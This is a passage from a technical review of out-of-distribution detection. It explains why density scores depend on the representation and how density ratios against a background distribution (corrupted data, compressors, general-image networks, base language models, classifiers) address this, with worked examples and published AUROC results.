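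Steinwart and colleagues prove that flagging inputs whose ratio is below λ is the same as flagging those that are more probably anomalous than not, if a fraction ε = λ/(1 + λ) of inputs are anomalies. The 5% false-alarm threshold in the example is a ratio of about 0.47, which corresponds to assuming that 32% of inputs are anomalies. If the true figure is 1%, the threshold makes sense only when missing an anomaly is about 47 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That may be reasonable in medicine, for instance, but a rule that accepts 95% of the training distribution doesn't make the trade-off explicit.

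### The entropy of the test data

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give another explanation of why ratios work. Let T be the distribution of some test data, with density t, and let p be the density under the model. At any point,

−log p = log(t/p) − log t

Averaging both sides over the test data gives

average of −log p = D(T‖P) + H(T)

D(T‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(t/p). It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. H(T), the entropy of the test data, is the average of −log t and doesn't depend on the model. If the test data have much lower entropy than the training data, they can have a higher average density than the training data even when the model is perfect and the divergence is large.

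Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem present this as complementary to Le Lan and Dinh's argument, but the two are more closely connected, because the entropy term that causes trouble is also the term that depends on the representation. The entropy is an average of log-densities, so a reparameterisation changes it by the average of log |det J| over the test data. The divergence is unchanged because it is an average of log-ratios.

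In the example, let the outliers be normal with mean 1 and variance 1. These are the figures in nats, the units that natural logarithms give:

| Test data | Divergence from P | Entropy in X | Average −log p in X | Entropy in Y | Average −log p in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Outliers with mean 1 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.92 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

On average, the density score orders the outliers correctly in X and incorrectly in Y, although only the entropy has changed. This is a small example of the house-number reversal.

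Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that typicality accounts for the entropy of the in-distribution data but not of the incoming data, so it doesn't solve this problem. Outliers with mean 2 and variance 1 have a divergence of 2 and an entropy in Y of −0.58, which add up to 1.42, the same total as for in-distribution data. A typicality test on a large batch would accept them in Y and flag them in X.

With a density ratio, the entropy of the test data appears once with each sign and cancels:

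average of log(p/q) = D(T‖Q) − D(T‖P)

With the background of variance 4, the average log ratio is 0.32 for the in-distribution and −0.06 for the outliers with mean 1, in both X and Y. Entropy cancels when the log ratio is averaged over inputs, whereas the volume factor cancels for each single input.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that the ratio works only if the test data is not much further from the background than the in-distribution data is. The narrow outliers with standard deviation 0.1 violate this condition. Their divergence from the background is 2.50, against 0.32 for the in-distribution data, and their average log-ratio of 0.69 makes them look more typical than the in-distribution data.

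#### Whether entropy explains the house numbers

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the entropy of CIFAR-10 or SVHN, which is difficult in so many dimensions. They inferred that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy because it is more complex. The scores from the original house-number experiment allow a rough check. Since the divergence cannot be negative, the entropy of the house numbers is at most their average score under a Glow trained on SVHN, apart from sampling error. Their average score under the CIFAR-10 Glow was 0.33 bits per dimension higher, so their divergence from that model is at least 0.33 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. This divergence is the same in every representation, and it shows that the distribution of house numbers is very far from the CIFAR-10 model's distribution. The density score does not reveal this because the entropy of the house numbers is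 low.

An average reversal doesn't by itself show that most individual images are in the wrong order, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound the proportion of wrongly ordered pairs, where each pair has one random OOD image and one random in-distribution image. If the average log-densities differ by k times the standard deviation of the within-pair difference, then at least 1 − 1/k² of pairs are in the wrong order. If k is 3, the density score's AUROC is at most about 0.11.

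They also acknowledge that entropy cannot be the whole explanation if, as Zhang and colleagues assume, CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports. The divergence from a perfect model would then be infinite, so no difference in entropy could outweigh it.

Their tentative suggestion to look for representations with lower entropy seems less useful. A change of units can lower the entropy of every dataset by the same amount without affecting the comparisons, because only the differences in entropy between datasets matter.

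Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, tested the entropy account by adding Gaussian noise to the house numbers only. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of celebrities, the density score did badly when the noise was very weak, but its AUROC rose quickly towards 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. If their pixel values cover a range of length 1, as is common for Glow, that is about 2.6 brightness levels. Noise of this strength has an entropy of 3.4 bits per dimension, and the entropy of the noisy images cannot be lower than that. The noisy house numbers must therefore average at least 3.4 bits per dimension under any model, which is close to the CIFAR-10 Glow's average of 3.46 on its own test images. The AUROC rises about where the entropy account predicts, which is good evidence that entropy can control the ranking,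 although the noise probably also moves the house numbers further from anything in CIFAR-10.

A real detector has no labels showing which inputs are outliers, so it cannot add noise only to those. Kim and Yoon therefore add more noise to inputs that are less similar to stored training images, as measured by a separate pre-trained network. This corrected the ranking across ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise, which they take as a sign that entropy determines the ranking. In this noise-only version, all the detector's information about an input comes from the similarity measure, and the density model only measures how much noise there is.

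### Older versions of the remedy

Statisticians and physicists met the same problem long before deep generative models. In the 1960s the physicist E. T. Jaynes objected that Shannon's formula for the entropy of a continuous variable, the average of −log p, depends on the variable's units and scale. He went back to the discrete case, in which entropy is unambiguous. Suppose N possible values lie along a line, packed more tightly in some places than in others, and let m(x) be the fraction of them per unit of length near x. Each value near x then has a probability of about p(x)/(N · m(x)), and the discrete entropy is approximately

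log N − average of log(p(x)/m(x))

The first term grows without limit as N increases but is the same for every distribution, so Jaynes dropped it. The second term contains the density ratio p/m, which stays the same under a change of variable because p and m change in the same way. This is why physicists call m the invariant measure. For example, the 256 stored levels of a pixel are evenly spaced in the file but, because of gamma correction, crowd together at the dark end when converted to light intensity. If m is defined by the spacing of the levels, the entropy is the same on both scales. If m is a probability density, Jaynes's entropy is minus the divergence of P from m.

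The dependence also affects significance tests. One natural P-value for an observation is the probability of getting a value whose density is no higher. For x = 2 in the running example, the P-value in X is the probability of a value at least 2 away from 0, which is 0.05. In Y the density peaks at x = 1, so the P-value is the probability that x is at least 1 away from 1, which is 0.52. An observation that is borderline significant in X is therefore ordinary in Y. Ranking by the ratio to the background instead of by density gives 0.05 in both. *Invariant P-values for Model Checking* (Evans and Jang, 2010) addresses more generally how to define appropriate P-values for checking a single hypothesised distribution.

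Smola, Song and Teo (2009) observe in *Relative Novelty Detection* that methods based on low density depend by design on the underlying measure of the space. Their formulation lets the user supply the reference measure as a sample from another distribution. As long as that sample has gone through the same processing as the data, the user doesn't need a formula for the reference measure or knowledge of how the camera or file format has changed the data.

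## Choosing the density in the denominator

A density ratio between two given distributions is the same in every representation, but someone still has to choose the background distribution. This denominator problem has four parts:

- Nobody knows the distribution of the outliers, so the background is a guess.
- The recipe that produces the background may itself depend on the representation. Running the same recipe on RGB files and on HSV files can produce two different distributions over pictures, and therefore two different ratios.
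- At an unfamiliar input, both densities are usually extrapolations. Neither network had training data there, so their ratio may show how the networks extrapolate, not how the distributions differ.
- Most recipes have settings. The obvious way to choose them is to try them on outliers, which the user doesn't have.

### Stand-ins for the outliers

Zhang and Wischik call the background an OOD proxy, because it stands in for the unknown outlier distribution in the Neyman–Pearson test. They show that many detectors are in effect density ratios with some proxy in the denominator, even when their inventors described them differently.

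For example, a common detector flags an image when a classifier is undecided about it, as measured by the entropy H(x) of its class probabilities. If the background density is proportional to exp(H(x)) · p(x), the ratio of p(x) to the background is a constant times exp(−H(x)), so thresholding the ratio is equivalent to thresholding the entropy. The implied outliers are familiar inputs, reweighted towards those that fall between classes. In the earlier example with classes centred at −1 and +1, the classifier is almost certain at x = 10, so the ratio is near its maximum and the detector accepts the point.

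One can write almost any score s(x) as a density ratio in the same way, by taking a background density proportional to exp(s(x)) · p(x). Being able to write a detector as a ratio is therefore not evidence that the detector is good. But the background describes the outliers that the detector assumes, and one can compare these with the inputs that are likely to occur.

Researchers in this area often want detectors to respond only to "semantics", such as the objects in a photograph. Zhang and Wischik also suggest using the background to define this vague word, so that the semantics of the in-distribution are the features that the background lacks. The objects are the semantics if the background contains photographs of many different things taken with similar cameras, but the camera is if the background contains the same objects photographed with other cameras. On this view, we decide which features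 matter when we choose the background, and can't use the detector to discover them.

They don't establish how well a background density chosen for one kind of outlier works on others. A small example shows that it can work badly.

### A background that points the wrong way

Suppose familiar sensor readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An engineer expects faults to raise the readings, so she chooses a normal background density with mean 2 and variance 1 for the denominator. The log of the density ratio at a reading x is then 2 − 2x.

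| Reading x | Density | Ratio to background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.0025 |
| −4 | 0.00013 | 22,026 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, the density score flags readings beyond ±1.96, and the ratio flags readings above 1.645. The density score therefore flags a reading of −4, but the ratio ranks it as far more normal than a reading of 0, because its density is low under the in-distribution and even lower under the background.

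If the faults follow the background, as the engineer expected, the ratio has an AUROC of 0.92 and the density score 0.86. If they instead centre on −4, the ratio's AUROC falls to 0.002, while the density score's rises to 0.995.

She could hedge by averaging several backgrounds. With an equal mixture of normal distributions centred at 2 and −2, the ratio at −4 falls to 0.005, so the detector flags that point. In general, an average of n backgrounds is at least 1/n of each of them at every point, so the ratio is at most n times the ratio from the best-suited background. The log-ratio is therefore at most log₂ n bits higher, or 3.3 bits for ten backgrounds, which is negligible for an image whose log-density runs to thousands of bits. This assumes that the densities are exact, and it can fail with fitted networks.

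### Corrupted training data

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from a problem in medicine. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will be given fragments from bacteria that nobody has catalogued yet. They trained an autoregressive network on 250-letter fragments from ten genera discovered before 2011, and used fragments of the same length from 60 genera discovered since 2016 as test outliers. The network's density score had an AUROC of only 0.626.

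GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, caused part of the problem. It strongly affected the density but is a poor guide to whether a genus is new, because it varies from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Ren and colleagues therefore treat each input as a background component, such as letter frequencies, plus an independent semantic component, such as the patterns typical of particular genera. If two networks model the background equally well, it cancels in the ratio of their densities and only the semantic component remains.

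The network meant to capture only the background component is trained on damaged copies of the familiar data. Each letter is replaced, with probability μ, by one drawn uniformly from A, C, G and T. At μ = 0.2, a sequence with 70% GC-content still has 66% on average, but a particular ten-letter pattern survives intact only about 20% of the time. The network therefore learns roughly the right letter frequencies but has much less chance to learn the patterns.

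The score is the log-density under the ordinary network minus the log-density under the background network, and a low value indicates an outlier. They applied the same recipe to images with PixelCNN++ networks, replacing pixel values with random levels from 0 to 255. Here are the AUROCs, averaged over ten training runs:

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Density score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
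| Known bacteria | New bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 |

The first two ratios also use a penalty on large network weights, which makes the background network smoother. The best competing method on the DNA data, an adjusted version of the classifier-based score ODIN, reached 0.697.

#### What the corrupted background represents

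Taken literally, this background density models outliers as noisy copies of the training data, but house numbers are not noisy copies of CIFAR-10 photographs. At μ = 0.1, the probability that all 3,072 values of an image stay unchanged is about one in 10^140. The background network has therefore never trained on a clean image, so the density it assigns to a clean house number is an extrapolation.

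A comparison by Ren and colleagues suggests that this extrapolation matters. They trained a classifier to separate familiar images from corrupted ones, which in the ideal case would learn the same kind of ratio. Its AUROC was 0.508 on house numbers and 0.455 on MNIST digits. They tuned its corruption rate separately, so the two ratios are not identical, but the gap between the two methods' results is very large. The two-network version probably succeeds largely because of something the networks share, such as a tendency to give smooth images high density whatever they trained on.

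#### Choosing the corruption rate

Ren and colleagues chose μ and the weight penalty using other outliers. For the DNA, they used 60 further genera, discovered between 2011 and 2016. For FashionMNIST they used NotMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts, and for CIFAR-10, greyscale versions of its images.

They also tried simulating outliers instead of using real ones, by corrupting 2% of the pixels in FashionMNIST images, and picked the settings that detected these best. The resulting background achieved an AUROC of 0.958 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, from which they conclude that the settings are easy to tune. But in the training run they report in detail, the same settings had an AUROC of 0.414 on the printed letters of NotMNIST, which is worse than chance. Across the nine combinations they tried, the AUROC on NotMNIST ranged from 0.358 to 0.798.

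#### Running the recipe in HSV

When μ is 0, the background equals the in-distribution and the ratio is 1 everywhere, while at 1 the background is uniform and the ratio is just the density score. Useful values lie in between, so part of the density score's dependence on representation remains. Dauncey and colleagues raise this objection because resampling pixels uniformly brings back a notion of volume.

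The effect of random corruption on a black pixel depends on the colour code. In RGB, replacing one channel with a random level almost always produces a red, green or blue speck. In HSV, a pixel with value 0 is black whatever its hue and saturation, so replacing either of those leaves it black. Corrupting a dark photograph in RGB therefore produces different images from corrupting it in HSV, and a network trained on one set learns a different background density from a network trained on the other.

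Some changes of representation don't affect how the data is corrupted. If a lookup table undoes gamma correction and the corruption procedure draws replacement pixels from the same 256 levels, relabeled, the corrupted images are the same as before. Renaming the letters of DNA also has no effect, but grouping them into triplets and replacing whole triplets changes the corruption.

Even a linear rescaling may matter when a network has to learn the densities. In Ren and colleagues' FashionMNIST experiments, the AUROC was 0.994 without rescaling and 0.936 with inputs rescaled to run from −1 to 1. They also trained the rescaled version for twelve times as many steps, so the rescaling may not be the cause of the difference.

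### The size of a compressed file

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) use no second network in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They noticed that images that compress well get high densities. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's log-density and its compressed size was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and compressor. They also gradually simplified images of random noise by averaging the pixels over larger and larger blocks, and the density rose as the blocks grew.

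Their score subtracts the compressed size. Let d be the number of values in an image and ℓ(x) the size of the compressed file in bits:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − ℓ(x)/d

A high score indicates an outlier, meaning that the model needs more bits to describe the image than a general-purpose compressor does. The model needs few bits to describe a blank frame, but the compressor needs even fewer, so the frame's score is high.

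S(x) is also based on a density ratio. If no file in a code is the beginning of another, the code satisfies Kraft's inequality, so the numbers 2^(−ℓ(x)) add up to at most 1 over all images. We can therefore treat them as the probabilities of a background q, which makes S(x) equal to log₂(q(x)/p(x)) divided by d. The outliers implied by this background are images that the compressor can store in few bits.

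The ratio also limits false alarms. Suppose p is exact and the detector flags images for which the compressor saves at least k bits. Every flagged image then has p(x) ≤ 2^(−k) · q(x). Since the values of q add up to at most 1, the flagged images have total probability at most 2^(−k) under the in-distribution. Requiring a saving of ten bits therefore keeps false alarms below one in a thousand, whatever the compressor. The same argument covers any background fixed in advance, so if p is exact, a bad background makes the detector miss outliers but doesn't add false alarms. Real networks give only an approximate p, so the limit doesn't strictly hold for them.

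#### The ideal compressor

Serrà and colleagues would ideally measure an image's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This is very nearly invariant. Suppose a reversible conversion f turns an image x into f(x). One way to output x is to run the shortest program for f(x) and then convert the result back, so

K(x) ≤ K(f(x)) + c

The Kolmogorov complexities of an image x and its re-encoding f(x) satisfy K(x) ≤ K(f(x)) + c, where c is roughly the length of the program that converts f(x) back to x and is the same for every image. Similarly, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c′. Changing the representation can therefore change the difference in complexity between two images by at most c + c′ bits. Changing the programming language also changes K by at most a constant.

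That constant can matter for small images. If each converter takes 100 bytes, c + c′ is 1,600 bits, or 0.52 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-sized image, which is about half the original gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It matters much less for larger images.

A background of 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the image x, hedges against every computable guess about the outliers at once. For any background that a program can compute, it gives each image at least a fixed fraction of that background's probability, and the fraction depends on the program's length. However, no algorithm can compute K(x) for every x, and a real compressor provides only an upper bound.

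#### Why PNG is not invariant

Real compressors exploit particular regularities in a particular encoding of the data. For instance, PNG can predict each channel value from its neighbours and store the difference, so a row of levels 100, 101, 102, 103 becomes a run of ones, which takes little space. Shuffling the 256 levels with a fixed random table barely changes K(x) for a large photograph, because a program can undo the shuffle with a table of about 1,700 bits. But neighbouring pixels no longer have similar levels, so the PNG file can grow by far more than 1,700 bits.

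HSV has a milder form of the same problem. The greys (120, 120, 121) and (121, 120, 120) are almost indistinguishable, but their hues are a third of the colour wheel apart. A PNG-like compressor applied to HSV values would use many extra bits to encode the hues of greyish photographs, so it would give a different background.

The choice of compressor also matters within RGB. These are Serrà and colleagues' AUROCs for Glow with three lossless compressors:

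| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | PNG | JPEG2000 | FLIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.841 | 0.493 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.787 | 0.974 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.794 | 0.701 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet photographs | 0.710 | 0.875 | 0.716 |

FLIF almost always produced the smallest files, and Serrà and colleagues tentatively suggest that better compressors make better detectors. The table only partly supports this, because JPEG2000 did better on two of the four pairs. They also tried using whichever compressor gave the smallest file for each image, which is close to averaging the backgrounds, but it made little difference because that was nearly always FLIF.

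These figures may be somewhat too high. Serrà and colleagues used the model's own training images as the familiar data, and a network usually gives those higher densities than new images from the same source. With Glow and FLIF, the score separated CIFAR-10's test images from its training images with an AUROC of 0.618, when it should have been 0.5. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) later applied the idea to diffusion models with a "Complexity Corrected Likelihood Ratio" and reported results comparable to the best generative detectors of the time.

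### A model of general images

In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) take the denominator from a network trained on real images, instead of using noise or a compressor. To find out why density reveals so little about what a network trained on, they trained Glow separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a large, varied collection of small images. Any two of these networks ranked images by density in almost the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.96. The local smoothness that all natural images share seems to account for most of the density, whichever collection the network trained on.

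The network's design contributes to this. Glow normally uses convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced these with fully connected layers and trained on FashionMNIST, the fit got much worse, from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension, but the AUROC of the density score on MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

Their background is a network trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. They make a copy of it, continue training the copy on the familiar data, and divide the copy's density by the original's. The implied outliers are ordinary pictures of other things. For Glow, they compared this background with two alternatives, PNG file sizes and a PixelCNN++ trained on the same general images:

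| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | No background | PNG | General-image Glow | General-image PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row shows that dividing by a background density can make a good detector worse. With house numbers as the familiar data, the plain density detects photographs almost perfectly, but dividing by the PNG background lowers the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Serrà and colleagues had tried house numbers as the familiar data, so they could not have seen this effect.

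#### Errors have to cancel too

The PixelCNN++ column is more surprising because the network was trained on the same images as the general-image Glow. On scenes, using it as the denominator turns a mediocre detector into one that is reliably wrong. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that PixelCNN++ encodes images in fewer bits than Glow, and that this advantage is much larger for CIFAR photographs than for house numbers. A difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension in that advantage shifts the comparison by about 300 bits per image.

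Suppose the log-density from the network in the numerator is too high by a(x), and the log-density from the background network in the denominator is too high by b(x). The log-ratio is then wrong by a(x) − b(x). Networks with the same design tend to make similar errors, which mostly cancel. If the designs differ, the remaining error can exceed the difference between the distributions.

Averaging background densities helps when we don't know what the outliers will be like, but it doesn't protect against unequal modelling errors. If we averaged the two general-image networks, PixelCNN++ would dominate the average wherever it gave much higher densities, and the ratio would fail in much the same way.

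#### When the background contains familiar data

80 Million Tiny Images includes the CIFAR images, so the background isn't purely a distribution of outliers. In theory this does no harm. Suppose the background is q = w · p + (1 − w) · r, where w is the share of familiar data and r is the distribution of everything else. Then

p/q = 1/(w + (1 − w) · r/p)

The ratio p/q rises whenever p/r rises, so dividing p by q ranks images in the same order as dividing it by r. Someone collecting a general background dataset therefore doesn't have to remove every in-distribution image from it.

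It helps if the background data also includes the outliers. In a test on brain scans, Schirrmeister and colleagues used one type of MRI scan as the familiar data and three others as the unfamiliar data. The density score had an AUROC of 0.533, and dividing by the general-image network's density raised it to 0.683. With a background network trained on all four types of scan, it reached 0.783, but a user who didn't know which scans to expect could not have trained that network.

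#### Carrying the background to another representation

This recipe would give the same background distribution in HSV, apart from errors in the retrained networks, because converting the collection to HSV doesn't change the distribution over pictures.

The background still works better for some outliers than for others. Static from a broken sensor resembles nothing in either training set, so both densities in its ratio are extrapolations. Schirrmeister and colleagues' results are also much weaker when the outliers resemble the familiar data. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to CIFAR-10's, the AUROC is only 0.668 with Glow and 0.635 with a matched pair of PixelCNN++ networks.

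On the standard test with house numbers, however, a denominator trained on general images performs about as well as one trained on corrupted images. The matched PixelCNN++ pair has an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.931 (standard error 0.032) for Ren and colleagues' corrupted background.

### A base language model

For text, a suitable background often exists already. Developers commonly take a base language model, trained on a huge and varied collection of text, and finetune it by training it further on text from one domain. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the base model's probability for a text by the finetuned model's. A high ratio indicates an outlier. Anyone who has both models can compute this ratio without further training.

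They argue that a uniform background over strings would be almost all gibberish, just as a uniform background over bitmaps is almost all static. Using a base model instead assumes that outliers are ordinary text about something else. The base model plays the same role for text that a network trained on general images plays for images.

The ratio also removes most of the effect of length, because every extra token lowers both probabilities and most of the reduction cancels. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 models on posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, and tested them on extracts from film reviews. The density score of the 7-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.008, because the extracts are much shorter than the posts. The ratio had an AUROC of 1.000.

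Nearly perfect scores on such distant outliers are not unusual. A 2023 detector that measures distances in the internal features of another pretrained model also scored between 0.990 and 1.000 on the same kind of test. Outliers from the same domain as the familiar text provide a more informative test. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, some of which fall outside the supported categories, the ratio raised the AUROC of the 7-billion-parameter model from 0.821 to 0.917. A method that also used the category labels reached 0.982.

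#### Spam that the ratio misses

Spam filtering provides a real version of the engineer's mistake. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues finetuned the same model only on legitimate messages, then tested whether it could detect spam:

| Messages | Density score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SMS messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Enron emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |

On SMS messages the ratio does clearly worse, and with a 13-billion-parameter model the gap widens to 0.957 for the density score against 0.810 for the ratio. The researchers point out that SMS spam often contains deliberate misspellings to get past filters, so it isn't ordinary language and violates the assumption behind the background. The density score detects a misspelt message because the finetuned model gives it a low probability. But the base model also gives it a low probability, so the ratio can look normal,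 like the reading of −4.

The ratio can also fail when the finetuned model hasn't learned a good distribution for the text being scored. MetaMath is a version of Llama 2 finetuned to solve mathematical problems. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues used its ratio to separate school mathematics questions from general yes-or-no questions, and the AUROC on the questions alone was 0.054. They attribute the low score to the questions being short and uninformative. When they instead had MetaMath answer each question and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, the AUROC rose to 0.716.

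#### Changing the encoding or the tokeniser

Converting the files from UTF-8 to UTF-16 does not change the ratio, provided both models receive the same tokens. If both models were retrained with a new tokeniser, their target distributions over texts would stay the same, although their errors could change, as with images. The base model is therefore a background over texts in the same sense that the general-image network is a background over pictures.

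#### Newer work

The ratio has since become a standard reference point for language models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes it alongside a study of Llama models which found that finetuning on in-distribution text can improve OOD detection. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) identifies a detector built on a finetuned model as the closest work to its own. That paper replaces the finetuned model with a small auxiliary model that learns how the large model's internal activations change from layer to layer. This avoids finetuning a large model, but without an explicit ratio of two text probabilities, cancellation no longer guarantees invariance.

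Published AUROCs aren't a fair way to rank the four recipes. The image results above come mostly from 2019 and 2020 and use Glow or PixelCNN++, the text results use far larger models, and Serrà and colleagues scored training images, whereas the others scored test images. A fairer comparison would use one pair of networks, held-out familiar data and several kinds of outlier, including some that the plain density already detects. Schirrmeister and colleagues came closest to this, and in their tests a general-image background with a matching network did best on average.

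## Learning the ratio directly with a classifier

Dividing one fitted density by another gives a good ratio only if the two models' errors cancel. A classifier trained to tell in-distribution samples from background samples can estimate the ratio without fitting either density, because simple algebra converts its output into a ratio. The method requires samples from the background but no formula for its density.

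### From class probability to density ratio

Suppose a fraction π of the training samples come from the in-distribution, with density p, and the rest come from the background, with density q. For each input x, the classifier outputs h(x), its estimated probability that x is in-distribution. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log h(x) for an in-distribution sample and −log(1 − h(x)) for a background sample. Near x, the average loss is proportional to

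−π · p(x) · log h − (1 − π) · q(x) · log(1 − h)

The derivative with respect to h is zero when π · p(x)/h = (1 − π) · q(x)/(1 − h), so the loss is lowest at

h(x)/(1 − h(x)) = (π/(1 − π)) · p(x)/q(x)

The factor π/(1 − π) is the number of in-distribution samples per background sample. It is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect how inputs are ranked. In the earlier example with a normal background of variance 4, the density ratio was 2.00 at x = 0 and 0.45 at x = 2. With equal numbers of samples, the ideal classifier outputs 0.67 and 0.31. With ten times as many background samples, it outputs 0.17 and 0.04.

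This derivation doesn't involve volume, because the loss is an average over samples. The ideal classifier therefore gives a picture the same output whether it is encoded in RGB or HSV.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that ranking images by density is equivalent to ranking them with an ideal classifier that separates in-distribution images from uniform noise. They argue that one shouldn't expect such a classifier to be very informative about photographs of other things.

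Steinwart and colleagues developed this idea into a general treatment of anomaly detection in 2005. They treat the data as one class and samples from a reference measure as the other, so finding the region where the density exceeds a threshold becomes a classification problem. The classifier's error rate on held-out samples also provides a way to compare two estimates of this region. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (2024), which uses the same approach for network security, points out that such comparisons are hard with data alone, which give no direct measure of how far an estimated region is from the true one.

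The choice of error measure also matters for invariance. According to *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010), a common measure is the volume of the set where the estimated and true regions disagree, which depends on the representation. Steinwart and colleagues instead used the probability of that set under the reference distribution, which does not depend on the representation, to calculate how quickly support vector machines, a type of classifier, approach the true region.

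### Three detectors in three sets of coordinates

Kasieczka and colleagues also trained a classifier in the experiment where an autoencoder and a normalising flow failed after a change of coordinates. The familiar data had mean 0 and the anomalies had mean 1. They trained the autoencoder and the flow on familiar data only. They trained the classifier to distinguish two samples, one containing only familiar data and the other a mixture of both, with anomalies making up 10% of the dataset. Particle physicists call this weak supervision because each point is labelled by the sample it came from, not by whether it is an anomaly.

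The classifier's score is h/(1 − h), where h is now the estimated probability that a point came from the mixed sample, so a high score indicates an anomaly. The familiar data in the mixed sample don't affect the ideal ranking, for the same reason that familiar images in a general background didn't. The classifier can therefore learn to rank points by the ratio of the anomalies' density to the familiar data's density without any labelled anomalies.

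The table compares the detectors in the original coordinates and after each of the two maps, the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF) and tanh(x + 2). Its last two columns are AUROCs calculated from the exact densities, as a guide to what perfect versions of the scores would achieve:

| Coordinates | Trained autoencoder and flow | Trained classifier | Exact density | Exact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
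| Original | Reasonable detection | Detects the anomalies | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Normal CDF | No detection | Same as original | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| tanh(x + 2) | Anomalies accepted preferentially | Same as original | About 0.2 | 0.84 |

The experiment supports the theory well, but it doesn't compare the methods fairly. The classifier had anomalies in its training data and the other two detectors had none, which explains why the exact ratio does better than the exact density even in the original coordinates. In a real search, the mixed sample may contain very few anomalies. Kasieczka and colleagues note that weak supervision does better when there are more anomalies, whereas the performance of unsupervised methods barely depends on the number.

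### Jets at the Large Hadron Collider

The same paper repeats the comparison on more realistic data. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes a public challenge in which teams searched simulated particle collisions for hidden signs of new physics. The challenge's development dataset has one million ordinary collisions, each producing two jets (narrow sprays of particles), and 100,000 collisions that produce a hypothetical heavy particle. That particle decays into two lighter ones, with masses of 500 and 100 GeV, each of which decays into a jet.

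The masses of the two jets, m₁ and m₂, are useful for finding these collisions. They vary over a wide range, so physicists often take logarithms first. By the change-of-variables formula, this multiplies the density by m₁ · m₂. If a collision with two 50 GeV jets and a collision with two 500 GeV jets have equal density in the masses, the second has 100 times the density of the first on the logarithmic scale.

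Kasieczka and colleagues used a normalising flow to select the most anomalous 1% of ordinary collisions on each scale. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events. The autoencoder's detection performance changed even more than the flow's, while the classifier's did not depend on the scale. The results were similar but less dramatic when they replaced two measurements of jet shape with one of them and their ratio. These are ordinary preprocessing choices, so the results are better evidence of a practical problem than the tanh example.

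Weak supervision suits particle physics because a new particle usually appears as an excess of fairly normal-looking collisions, not as a single bizarre one. A reference sample is also often available, because if the new particle has a definite mass, collisions with somewhat higher or lower total mass should contain few of its decays. The CATHODE method fits a density to those collisions, uses it to generate artificial background at the mass of interest, and trains a classifier to separate the artificial collisions from the real ones. The density is used only to generate samples, and the classifier estimates the ratio.

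#### A flow on real collisions

Researchers still use plain density scores on collider data. In *Likelihood-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in CMS Dijet Events*, Bhavishya, Rasineni and Immadi (2026) trained a flow on 378,278 collisions recorded by the CMS detector and examined the 379 with the lowest density. They described each collision by 61 quantities, replaced angles by their sines and cosines, and standardised the continuous quantities. Standardising can't change how the collisions rank by density. The angle encoding removes the artificial jump between −180° and 180°, but the sine and cosine of an angle always lie on a circle, which has no area, so strictly speaking the pair has no density in the plane. The flow can only approximate the pair's distribution with a narrow ridge. The same problem arises when the inputs include two measurements and their ratio.

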